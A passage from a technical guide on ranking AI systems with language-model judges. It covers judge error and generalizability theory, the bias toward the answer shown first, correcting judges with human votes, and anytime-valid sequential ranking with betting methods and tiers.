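| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 4.5 times |

The loss grows as the behaviour becomes rarer, because most conversations then fall well below the threshold and all count the same.

The abandonment rate in the running example is a rate of this kind. If abandonment were the extreme end of a normally distributed scale of firmness, and a judge could grade every conversation on that scale, ranking A and B would take about 340 conversations with each system instead of 1,500. Real grades may be distributed quite differently, for instance with most conversations at 1 and a few at 9, and the reduction would then be smaller.

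An evaluator still has reasons to keep the threshold. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues compared Opus 4.1's grades with human grades on 40 transcripts and found the closest agreement at the low and high ends, so the differences between middle grades may mean little. The rate and the average can also measure different things. A system that gets a 6 in every conversation has a rate of 0% and an average of 6, while one that gets a 1 in 80% of conversations and an 8 in the rest has a rate of 20% and an average of 2.4. The second system looks worse by the rate but better by the average, so an evaluator has to decide before testing whether the property is how strongly a system usually shows the behaviour or how often it shows a severe form of it.

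## Judge errors that more test items do not remove

A judge can misread one system in the same way on every question. Suppose D often softens its replies with a half-apology, so the judge mistakes 8% of the conversations in which D holds its answer for ones in which it gives in. D's true abandonment rate is 13.0% and E's is 18.4%, but these errors raise D's measured rate to about 20%. Adding conversations then makes the wrong ranking more likely. With 540 conversations per system, which would be enough with an accurate judge, the evaluator ranks D below E 74% of the time. With 5,400, this rises to 98%.

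This error carries over to new questions. A script that checks the final answer against a key would avoid it but can't assess hedging, and many properties have no key. The counts below are of test items, judges and judgements. One judgement covers one answer, or two in a comparison.

### Where the variation in a score comes from

Anand analyses such errors with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that separates the sources of variation in a score. Each score is the overall average plus a deviation for every source in this table:

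| Source | Example | What makes the error smaller |
|---|---|---|
| System (s) | D holds its answers more firmly than E | Nothing: this is the quantity of interest |
| Item (i), judge (j), item by judge (ij) | A hard question, a strict judge, a judge who is strict about medicine | Cancels between systems |
| System by item (si) | D is weak on medicine | More items |
| System by judge (sj) | The judge misreads D's half-apologies | More judges |
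| System by item by judge (sij) | The judge misreads D only on medicine | More items or judges |
| Noise (e) | The judge scores the same answer differently the second time | More items, judges or repeats |

If all systems face the same judges, the effect of a strict judge cancels, just as the effect of a hard shared question does. The interactions with the system do not cancel. With n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repeats of each judgement, they give a system's average score an error variance of

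σ²_δ = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

Adding items shrinks every error term except σ²_sj/n_j, because the number of items divides all the others. The σ²_sj/n_j term is the error from a judge's consistent leniency or harshness toward one system, and only adding judges reduces it.

The evaluator needs genuine repeats to separate the last two rows of the table. In Anand's study, the service that ran the judges initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

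### The ceiling for one judge

Reliability is the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

With one judge, n_j is 1. As the number of items grows without limit, every term that contains n_i goes to zero and only σ²_sj remains. Reliability therefore can't rise above

ceiling = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

The difference between two systems' averages has variance 2σ²_δ, so it must exceed 1.96√(2σ²_δ) to be significant at the 5% level. Anand calls this threshold the minimum detectable difference, although a true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time. With one judge, the threshold can't fall below 1.96√(2σ²_sj), however many items are used.

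The next table uses the variances from Anand's data for MT-Bench questions, scored from 0 to 5. The variance between systems is 0.044, the system-by-judge variance is about 0.029, and the three terms that shrink with more items add up to about 0.67 before they are divided by the number of items.

| Items | Judges | Judgements per system | Detectable difference | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
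| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Two judges scoring 30 items do almost as well as one judge scoring an unlimited number. With 120 judgements per system, Anand finds that the best split is 30 items and four judges. Repeating judgements was not worthwhile at any of the budgets examined, because a new item or judge averages out the same noise and other errors as well.

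The formulas treat the judge as one of many the evaluator might have used. If the question is only which system this particular judge scores higher, there is no system-by-judge error, and the evaluator can answer it with enough items. The ceiling matters when the ranking should also hold for other competent judges. Error bars calculated from the items alone leave out system-by-judge error, and in Anand's data they were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

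### How high the ceiling is

To measure these variances, Anand collected about 350,000 judgements of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges scored the same answers three times on one general 0–5 scale. The items came from three public benchmarks and a set that Anand selected because systems differed on it.

| Item set | Items used | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
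|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 42 | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Selected items | 30 | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 17 | 0.792 | 0.918 |

The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. Without these three, a single judge can pass the conventional threshold of 0.8 on every set except MT-Bench. Anand treats the six-judge figures, which are much less alarming than the nine-judge ones, as the main result.

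The scoring instructions matter about as much as the choice of judges. Anand replaced the general scale with MT-Bench's own template, which uses a 1–10 scale and supplies reference answers for some questions. On matched data, the nine-judge panel's ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 (one judge dropped out), and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. The number of judges needed also depends heavily on the number of items. For MT-Bench with the general scale, Anand gives a requirement of 25 judges when all nine judges are in the pool, but by the table of detectable differences above, five are enough if they score 80 items.

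With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of items, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand also collected 60 judge-measured improvements from published papers and converted them to the same scale. Their median was 0.28 points, and all 17 on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's threshold of 0.54. Using the nine-judge panel and the general scale made these thresholds higher. If the systems' spread stayed the same, the six-judge ceiling would lower the MT-Bench limit with unlimited items from 0.47 to about 0.29 points, which is still above the median MT-Bench improvement of 0.17.

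Judges misorder closely matched systems more often. Adjacent systems in the top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average, and a single judge would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. On MT-Bench, more than half of the variance between systems came from prompt configurations. For ranking the models themselves, the nine-judge ceiling is only 0.404.

The study is a single-author preprint with data available on request, so nobody else has yet confirmed the numbers. The figures for full-length benchmarks are also extrapolated from 17–42 items. The existence of a ceiling follows from the algebra, but its height depends on the data.

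An evaluator who adds judges should choose them from different model families. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them. Running the same judge through another provider added almost no independent information.

### Judging two answers at once

Anand also tested binary comparisons, with four judges comparing 12 systems against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items, twice in each presentation order. For the 11 systems with complete data, the ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from separate scoring and that one judge is enough for comparisons.

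The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order of presentation, and the interval's lower limit was 0.824. Anand's observation that these lower limits exceed every ceiling for separate scores is true only of the nine-judge panel. With six current judges, the ceilings for separate scores were as high as 0.929. The two tests also used different numbers of systems, items and judges.

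One judge may be unable to separate close systems even when the ceiling is high. The systems in this test won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, so even a fairly large judge error was small next to the differences between them. With a system-by-judge variance of 0.0011, one judge can't detect a difference in win rates below about 9.2 percentage points, however many items the evaluator adds. On the 805 items of AlpacaEval 2, the limit is 9.8 points, and a second judge lowers it to 7.1.

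The median improvement among 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, and 70% were below the one-judge limit. Anand attributes this to measuring small improvements with a few hundred binary results. At 805 items, however, the system-by-judge term accounts for nearly 90% of the error variance. The judge is therefore the main source of error in comparisons too, at least between systems this close.

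### The answer shown first

Comparisons also introduce an error that separate scores don't have. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. If D beats E 52% of the time, averaged over both orders, the same advantage would mean that D wins 56.3% of comparisons when it comes first and 47.7% when it comes second. An evaluator who always showed E first would rank E above D, and adding questions would make that wrong ranking look more certain.

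Judging every pair of answers in both orders solves this. The advantage adds 4.3 points to D's win rate in one order and subtracts 4.3 in the other, so the average is 52% again. This doubles the number of judgements, from 1,400 to 2,800 in the running example. The number of model runs stays at 2,800 because the evaluator can reuse the stored conversations.

If judgements are the main expense, the evaluator can choose the order at random for each question instead. A would still beat B in 60% of comparisons, so the 144 comparisons calculated earlier would still be enough. Judging both orders makes more sense when model runs are expensive, because it gets more information from each pair of runs.

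Comparing every system with the same opponent and always showing the system first can distort the ranking, because the advantage of being shown first can differ between systems. In Anand's test, this advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems, and the largest was 25 points. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each win rate came from only about 20 items. Balancing the orders removes each system's own advantage as well as the average one.

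### Direct comparison against separate scores

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether a judge's comparisons match a reference better than its separate scores do. This is a different question from whether judges agree with each other.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs of responses tied. Always picking the response with the highest score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given.

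Landesberg then gave the same judge 7,000 pairs to compare directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. When the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one response, the judge nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could detect many differences that its scores did not record. However, 500 of the 7,000 pairs contained a deliberately bad response, which made the overall results look better. In a stricter test that used four responses per prompt and counted all the text processed, comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring each response separately.

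Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, also found that judges were more accurate when they saw two responses together. Their data set contains 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, with human grades from 1 to 5 for how native-like each response is. The judge graded both responses side by side, and Whitehouse and colleagues inferred its preference from the two grades. Across the eight judges they tested, 37% to 45% of preferences (including ties) were correct with separate grading, compared with 50% to 59% with side-by-side grading. Showing the judge three graded examples before each separate grade helped much less.

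Separate scores did as well or better in Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. They had five open-weight models assess fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional speeches. Plain scores from 1 to 9 bunched on a few numbers, and comparisons usually beat them. But a judge's next-word probabilities show how close it came to giving another score. A judge that gives 60% probability to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 10% to a 6 has a weighted score of 7.2. With this weighting and five worked examples in the prompt, separate scores from the largest model, Qwen-2.5-72B, had these rank correlations with the human order:

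| Property | Comparisons | Weighted separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The first difference is within the margin of error. This is still a strong result for separate scores, because the human ranking came from comparisons, which should favour judging by comparison. Each text was also compared 20 to 38 times on average but scored separately only once.

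The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Landesberg's judge had to choose between responses to a single prompt, so when responses tied, it could only choose at random. An evaluator who ranks systems averages hundreds of scores, and two systems can tie on most questions and still have different averages. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement with a reference may be an adequate check for ranking systems.

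In Whitehouse and colleagues' data, the people who supplied the reference grades had also seen both responses together. A judge that saw only one response had less information than they did, which may explain part of its lower accuracy. In Licht and colleagues' data, weighting the possible scores by the judge's probabilities restored much of the detail that whole-number scores lose. Weighting does little when a very confident judge puts nearly all its probability on one number, which is why Llama-3.3-70B's scores stayed bunched.

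Comparisons therefore look most useful when answers are close and separate scores are coarse. Finer scores, when available, may rank systems as well with far fewer judgements. Reading the probabilities requires access to the internals of the judge but not of the systems under test, so an evaluator with black-box access to A to H can still use an open-weight judge. With a closed judge, averaging repeated scores would approximate the weighted score but require more calls to the judge.

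### Errors that judges share

If judges differ in quality, an evaluator can give more weight to the better ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a sensitivity γ_k:

P(A beats B according to judge k) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ_k(w_A − w_B))

A judge with a sensitivity near zero decides almost at random, so it contributes little. The method estimates the strengths and sensitivities together, without human verdicts. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. The intervals of a model that treated all judges alike contained them less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around biased estimates. If every judge sees every pair equally often, however, this bias distorts the distances between systems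 but not their order.

The sensitivities can't correct for a judge that misreads D, because in this model all judges favour the same system in any given pair and differ only in how consistently they do so. If most of the panel misread D's half-apologies, the method would count the error as a weakness of D and give less weight to any judge that read them correctly.

A larger panel of judges doesn't remove a shared error either. On the three public benchmarks in Anand's study, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Judges who all like long answers will agree with one another and produce a reliable ranking that partly measures length.

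Anand also compared judges with human experts on SummEval, an older set of summaries from 16 systems. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with the experts' ranking (Kendall's τ) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Panels of every size identified between 23% and 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19% for guessing. The evaluator needs information from outside the panel to detect an error that all its judges share.

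### Correcting a judge with human comparisons

One source of such information is a small sample of human verdicts. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, combine a few human comparisons with many by a language-model judge. The corrected win rate of a system is

λ · J_large + (H_small − λ · J_small)

J_large is the judge's win rate for the system on the large sample. H_small and J_small are the human and judge win rates on the small sample, where both gave verdicts. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

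Suppose the judge prefers A to B on 45% of 10,000 questions. On 200 other questions that people also judged, the judge prefers A 47% of the time and people prefer A 61% of the time. With λ = 1, the corrected win rate is 45% + (61% − 47%) = 59%. The judge's bias affects both J_large (45%) and J_small (47%), so it cancels on average, even if the judge prefers the wrong system.

The saving depends on how well the judge predicts individual human verdicts. With unlimited judge comparisons and the best λ, the evaluator needs 1 − ρ² times as many human comparisons as without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. Ordering A and B takes 144 human comparisons without a judge. If the judge also prefers A 60% of the time, the number changes as follows:

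| Judge agrees with people on | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% of questions | 124 |
| 80% of questions | 95 |
| 90% of questions | 54 |

A judge that agrees with people four times out of five therefore saves only about a third of the human comparisons.

Chatzi and colleagues use the corrected win rates and their uncertainty to construct rank sets that contain all the true ranks with a chosen probability, as long as the samples are large. They tested the method on 12 models from Arena, with 990 human comparisons and more than 5,000 others made only by the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, uncorrected comparisons gave narrow rank sets, but the most likely rank differed from the rank in a much larger human sample for seven of the 12 models. Correction reduced this to three. The method balanced narrowness and accuracy better than the 990 human comparisons alone when the judge was GPT-4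 or Claude 3 Opus, but not when it was GPT-3.5.

### How much human sampling PP-Rank can save

The 2024 method assumes that systems are paired at random. Sargent and colleagues developed PP-Rank for platforms that choose pairs based on earlier votes. It first has the judge predict the result of every pair on a large set of prompts that have no human votes. For each human vote, it then adds a correction, which is the difference between the vote and the judge's prediction, divided by the probability that the platform would choose that pair. This division prevents rarely chosen pairs from having too little influence. PP-Rank then ranks the systems by the Bradley–Terry strengths that best balance the predictions and corrections. The weight on the judge can differ from pair to pair, and it approaches zero if the judge's predictions are useless. In large samples, adding the judge therefore doesn't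 make the strengths less precise overall than using human votes alone.

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten models, using 30,000 prompts that only the judge had assessed and 10,000 simulated human votes from a reward model, a language model trained to predict preferences. The average squared error of the strengths fell by 36%, which would otherwise take about 56% more votes. PP-Rank certified the best model in 74% of trials, against 52% with votes alone and the same type of sampling. It recovered the full order of the ten models in 36% of trials, against 29%. Language models also acted as the judge, so the judge and the simulated voters may have agreed more than a judge and real people would.

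A second experiment measured how much money the judge could save. It used four invented systems with prices taken from real models, ranging from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. PP-Rank let the platform run the expensive systems less often without losing precision.

| Correlation of the judge with true preferences | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
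| 0 | 0.2% |

The largest saving requires a judge that knows the exact probability of every human preference. The savings are in the cost of running the systems, while the number of human votes stayed at 5,000. The percentages would be smaller if the systems had similar prices.

Sargent and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a judge can replace people. Suppose human votes on D against E are partly random, and the platform chooses this pair so rarely that its share of all votes approaches zero. Then no well-behaved estimate of D's win rate has an error that shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the total number of votes. The estimate can still converge to the truth, but more slowly, because only votes on D against E show how far off the judge's predictions for that pair are, and the number of those votes grows too slowly. The human comparisons could stop altogether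 only if the judge reproduced every individual vote.

The people who supply the votes can also have system-by-judge errors. In Anand's analysis of SummEval, the variance of these errors was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for language-model judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. By the ceiling formula, one language-model judge could reach a reliability of at most about 0.9, one expert 0.75 and one crowd worker 0.60. These figures cover one quality of one kind of text, and the experts' verdicts may still be closer to the property the evaluator cares about. But if one person gives all the human verdicts, the correction replaces the judge's bias with that person's, so the evaluator should divide even a small human sample among several people.

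## Choosing the next test and deciding when to stop

Most formulas for rank sets assume that the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance and looks at the results once. Evaluators often check results as they arrive, concentrate on the closest systems and stop when the order looks clear. This adaptive testing requires fewer tests, but each extra look at the results raises the chance of a false result. Comparing some pairs more often than others can also shift the estimated ranking if the statistical model doesn't fit the data. The counts below are numbers of questions, each given to every system still being tested, except where they are labelled as votes, which are binary comparisons.

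### Repeated looks

Suppose two systems are equally good, and an evaluator checks the results as they accumulate, stopping as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who checks only once will wrongly declare a winner 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks, this rises to 19%, and with 50 checks to 32%. An evaluator who never stopped checking would be certain to find a statistically significant difference eventually.

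In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and recalculated ordinary 95% rank sets at 200 evenly spaced looks. The sets contained at least one false statement in 30% of runs with one common paired test and in 51% with another. With a single planned look, the same tests led to false statements in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated looks caused most of the errors.

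Six equal models are a hard case. When two pairs among the six were tied, the error rates were 9.7% and 18%. When the closest models differed by 0.4 percentage points, the rates were 4.6% and 11.7%. On real results for twenty leading models, suitable tests produced false statements in at most 4% of runs. Checking the results repeatedly therefore causes the most errors when several models are equal, and the evaluator can't know in advance whether they are.

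The same problem affects the score of a single system. *CELEUS* points out that a 95% interval can contain the true score less than 95% of the time when an evaluator keeps updating it and uses it to decide when to stop. The adaptive ranking method for continuous scores described earlier also checks its confidence repeatedly, so its 95% confidence level is not guaranteed either.

### Betting on each pair

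Khosravi and Huo replace the usual test with an imaginary bet. For the claim "B is better than C", a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on every question. If x_B and x_C are the two systems' scores on a question, then

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(x_B − x_C))

In the running example, a system scores 1 if it holds its answer and 0 if it gives in. With λ = 0.25, the capital grows by a quarter when only B holds, shrinks by a quarter when only C holds, and stays the same otherwise.

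If B is no better than C, the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/δ to δ. At δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning one unit into 20. This limit holds however long the betting continues, so the evaluator can check the capital after every question and stop at any time.

The best stake depends on how often B wins the questions that separate the two systems. If B wins 60% of them, the best stake is 20%. Since the evaluator doesn't know this share, Khosravi and Huo use five gamblers with stakes of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%, and call their average capital the wealth of the claim. In a simulation with six close models, the method certified only 7 of the 15 pairwise differences after 20,000 questions with a single stake of 25%, but 14 with the five stakes. If the better system wins less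 than about 50.8% of the separating questions, even the smallest stake is too large, so the capital shrinks towards zero in the long run and the method may never certify the difference.

The bet can also account for a fixed set of questions running out. Suppose B leads C by ten points with 40 questions left. To match or beat B over the whole set, C would have to outscore it by an average of at least 0.25 points per remaining question. An equal score on the next question is therefore evidence for B, and the adjusted bet gains from it.

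### Eliminating orderings among three systems

With eight systems there are 56 claims that one system is better than another, and any of them could reach a high wealth by luck. Khosravi and Huo therefore test complete orderings, including those with ties. They eliminate an ordering when the average wealth of all the claims that contradict it reaches 1/δ. Averaging works however strongly the systems' scores are correlated.

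Suppose the evaluator tests only A, B and C from the running example. After about 2,150 questions, the wealth is typically around 85 for "B is better than C", 21 for "A is better than B" and several million for "A is better than C". The three opposite claims have wealths near zero. Three systems have 13 possible orderings, and at δ = 0.05 the method eliminates those with an average of 20 or more:

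| Ordering | Average wealth of the claims it denies | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | Near 0 | Yes |
| A and B tied, then C | 21/4 = 5 | Yes |
| B, then A, then C | 21/3 = 7 | Yes |
| A, then B and C tied | 85/4 = 21 | No |
| A, then C, then B | 85/3 = 28 | No |
| The eight orderings with C level with A or above it | Millions | No |

An ordering without ties contradicts three claims that one system is above another. An ordering with one tie contradicts four, because neither tied system is above the other. C is third in all the remaining orderings, so its rank set is {3} and the rank set for each of A and B is {1, 2}. The evaluator therefore already knows that A and B are the top two.

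The true ordering drops out only if the average wealth of false claims reaches 20 at some point, which happens with probability at most 5%. As long as the true ordering remains, anything that holds in all the remaining orderings is true. So with probability at least 95%, all the rank sets are correct at every look.

To certify that A is better than B, the evaluator still has to eliminate the ordering in which they tie. That requires a wealth of 80, which the evaluator reaches after about 2,900 questions on average. An equally strict test that checks the results only once, at a planned point, would need about 2,400 questions for an 80% chance of certifying the difference and about 3,100 for a 90% chance. The 1,500 conversations calculated earlier for A and B were enough only because the method used there always names a winner.

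Eight systems have 545,835 possible orderings, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. For longer lists, Khosravi and Huo give a faster rule that may certify slightly fewer differences.

### Retiring systems

An evaluator who only wants to know the top three can stop testing H long before the order of C and D is clear. Khosravi and Huo call this retiring a system. The wealths of its claims then stay fixed, and the guarantee still holds even though the decision to retire it depended on the results, but a retired system can't be brought back later.

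The savings depend strongly on the goal and on how close the systems are. The simulated models in this table answered up to 5,000 questions, and the real ones took the MMLU knowledge test:

| Goal | Share of a full evaluation |
|---|---|
| Top three of 20 simulated models, stopping all of them together | 84% |
| Top three of 20 simulated models, retiring each separately | 22% |
| Full order of 6 simulated models | 51% |
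| Full order of 20 simulated models | 90% |
| Top three of the 20 best real models | 31% |
| Top three of all 395 real models | 6.2% |

The last figure, 6.2% of 395 evaluations, is about 24 full runs, compared with about six for 31% of 20. The percentage is low because most of the 395 models are far from third place and are retired almost at once. Among the top twenty, the saving was smaller on other benchmarks. Finding the top three took 57% of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and 68% of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On two benchmarks where the top twenty were nearly indistinguishable, retirement saved almost nothing.

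### What the freedom to look costs

The betting method finds fewer differences early on than ordinary rank sets do. A quarter of the way through a benchmark, it had certified up to eight percentage points fewer of the true differences among the twenty leading models. The gap was larger for all 395 models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the betting method had certified 19% of the true differences and ordinary rank sets 35%. By the halfway point, the betting method matched or beat the strongest fixed-sample method on five of six benchmarks for the leading twenty, and was four points behind on the sixth.

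At the end of a benchmark, the betting method certifies far more differences than ordinary methods. It does so because the adjusted bet uses the fact that the ranking on those questions is then known exactly, not because its test is more powerful. Ordinary methods treat the questions as a sample from a larger population, and once all 14,042 MMLU questions had been used, they certified only 55% to 58% of the differences among the top twenty. An evaluator who wants conclusions about new questions can't use the adjustment and faces the uncertainty that ordinary methods account for.

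Even with the betting method, half a benchmark is often too little to certify most differences between the best systems. Among the eight highest-scoring models, the method had certified an average across six benchmarks of about 8 out of 27.5 differences by the halfway point and 26 by the end.

An evaluator could instead schedule a few looks at the results in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. Khosravi and Huo tried this with ten looks. Without a correction for the number of pairs, the scheduled tests settled the top three of 20 simulated models in 56% of runs and produced a false statement in 2.7%. Betting settled the top three in 99% of runs with about the same number of tests. When Khosravi and Huo corrected for the number of pairs, the scheduled tests' 56% fell to 3%. Part of the difference from betting is again because the scheduled tests did not account for the set of questions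 being fixed.

### Choosing questions

The betting method lets the evaluator choose when to drop a system, but not which question comes next. The questions must come in random order, because choosing a question based on earlier scores could favour one system.

Other methods do choose the questions. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, look for the best model by picking questions on which the leading candidates gave the most dissimilar responses. On 23 data sets, this needed up to 81.8% fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative. Every candidate still has to respond to the whole pool of questions first, so the method saves only on reference answers. It also works within a budget set in advance and doesn't give a probability that the chosen model is the best.

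Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always help. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared several rules for choosing questions to estimate one model's performance, using methods that keep the results valid no matter how often they are checked. On their synthetic data, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than the adaptive rules.

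### Votes and repeated runs

Khosravi and Huo's method needs a score for every system on the same questions, so it can't use pairwise votes. It also assumes that each system has a single ability, so it can't represent the cycles that votes can contain, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, developed a betting method for votes. It chooses the next pair by a kind of tournament based on earlier results, and the evaluator can stop at any time. As Khosravi and Huo describe it, the method corrects separately for every ordered pair. With eight systems, each of the 56 claims may fail with probability 0.05/56, so the betting wealth for each claim has to reach 1,120 instead of 20. The method uses the links between claims only afterwards. For instance, once it has certified A over B and B over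 C, the evaluator can conclude that A is better than C.

This correction requires fewer extra votes than it seems to, because wealth grows exponentially. If A wins 60% of votes against B and the stake is 20%, wealth takes about 150 votes on average to reach 20 and about 350 to reach 1,120. Halving the threshold would save only 34 votes. Khosravi and Huo also found a small difference when they applied both corrections to identical simulated scores. Eliminating whole orderings certified about 7% more differences after 500 questions, and at most 3% more after 4,000.

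In an earlier section, stopping each pair at a fixed lead took only about 75 comparisons, but that rule requires knowing that the better system wins at least 60% of the time. Betting works without that knowledge and also protects against falsely claiming that one of two equal systems is better.

Neither method is designed for running the same benchmark several times. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K. In nine of the runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, always because three closely matched models changed places. Their simulations also show that methods for a stream of independent questions can lead to false claims when a benchmark is repeated, for example when two models do better on different questions but have almost equal averages.

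Gao and colleagues' method combines the evidence within each run in proportion to the number of questions. It certified 41 of the 45 pairs on GSM8K after two runs. The runs must be independent, which they would not be if a service returned stored replies.

| Method | Data it accepts | What the evaluator can decide during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Huo | Scores from 0 to 1 for all systems on the same questions, in random order | When to retire each system and when to stop |
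| Gu and colleagues | Pairwise votes on independent prompts | Which pair to compare next and when to stop |
| Gao and colleagues | Complete, independent runs of a fixed benchmark | After which run to stop |

*AnyRank* (2026) combines similar sequential tests with a rule for sampling some of the ranked policies (programs that choose actions) more often than others. It limits the chance of making any false claim. By contrast, the active ranking algorithm of Heckel and colleagues guarantees its result only when its own stopping rule ends the test.

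### Comparing some pairs more often than others

An adaptive platform usually compares closely matched systems most often. This does no harm if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because every pair's results are then consistent with the same strengths. If the model is wrong, the most frequently compared pairs influence the fitted strengths more, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this.

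Leaving the running example's strengths aside, suppose D beats E in 55% of votes and F in 60%, while E beats F in 90%. No set of Bradley–Terry strengths produces these three win rates. If the platform collects equally many votes on each pair, the fitted model ranks E first, because E's large advantage over F outweighs its narrow loss to D. If the platform instead compares D with E more than three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted model ranks D first, even though the voters' preferences are the same.

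The remedy is to divide each vote's influence by the probability π with which the platform chose that pair. Suppose it chooses D and E 80% of the time and each of the other pairs 10% of the time:

| Pair | Votes out of 1,000 | Weight per vote (1/π) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 800 | 1.25 | 1,000 |
| D and F | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| E and F | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

In the unweighted votes, D has 500 wins and E has 450. After weighting, D has 1,150 and E has 1,350, so E is first again, as it would be with equal numbers of votes. In general, the weighted fit chooses the strengths so that, for every system,

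Σ (y_t − P_t)/π_t = 0

The sum runs over the votes involving that system. Here y_t is 1 if the system won vote t and 0 if it lost, P_t is the model's estimate of its chance of winning, and π_t is the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment. The platform has to record π_t when it chooses each pair, and weighting can't help with a pair that it never compares.

Weighting makes the ranking independent of the platform's choices, but it doesn't prove that E is better than D, since voters who see the two side by side still prefer D. Giving every pair equal weight is a decision about what the ranking should mean, and the evaluator should make it before testing.

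Weighting also makes the estimates noisier. These 1,000 weighted votes contain, by a common rule of thumb, about as much information as 420 votes of equal weight, because the 200 votes with a weight of 10 dominate the result. PP-Rank, which adds a judge's predictions to human votes, uses the same weights. Weighting doesn't solve the problem of repeated looks, though. Sargent and colleagues guarantee PP-Rank's rank sets only for a look planned in advance.

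### Reporting ties and tiers

Even large platforms may be unable to determine how systems rank. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the first-placed system's rank set ran from 1 to 29, and the rank sets of the top five systems contained 27 ranks on average. Halving the uncertainty in the strengths would take about four times as many votes and might still not separate the leaders.

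An evaluator who wants a full ranking has to keep testing until they can tell the two closest systems apart. If two systems are exactly equal, testing can end only by wrongly ranking one above the other. Reporting only what the data supports gives useful answers much sooner.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator scores all eight systems and requires a wealth of 1,120 for each claim. Certifying the full order takes about 4,400 questions, because A and B are so close. After about 1,650 questions, the method has typically certified 25 of the 28 pairs. Only the order within A and B, B and C, and C and D is still open. The rank sets at that point are:

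| System | Possible ranks | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1 |
| B | 1–3 | 1 |
| C | 2–4 | 2 |
| D | 3–4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 3 |
| F | 6 | 4 |
| G | 7 | 5 |
| H | 8 | 6 |

These tiers follow Khosravi and Huo's definition. A system is in the first tier if the method has certified no other system above it. Otherwise, it is one tier below the lowest tier that contains a system certified above it. A system therefore isn't necessarily worse than every system in a higher tier. For example, C is in the second tier because A is better, but the data don't yet show that B is better than C.

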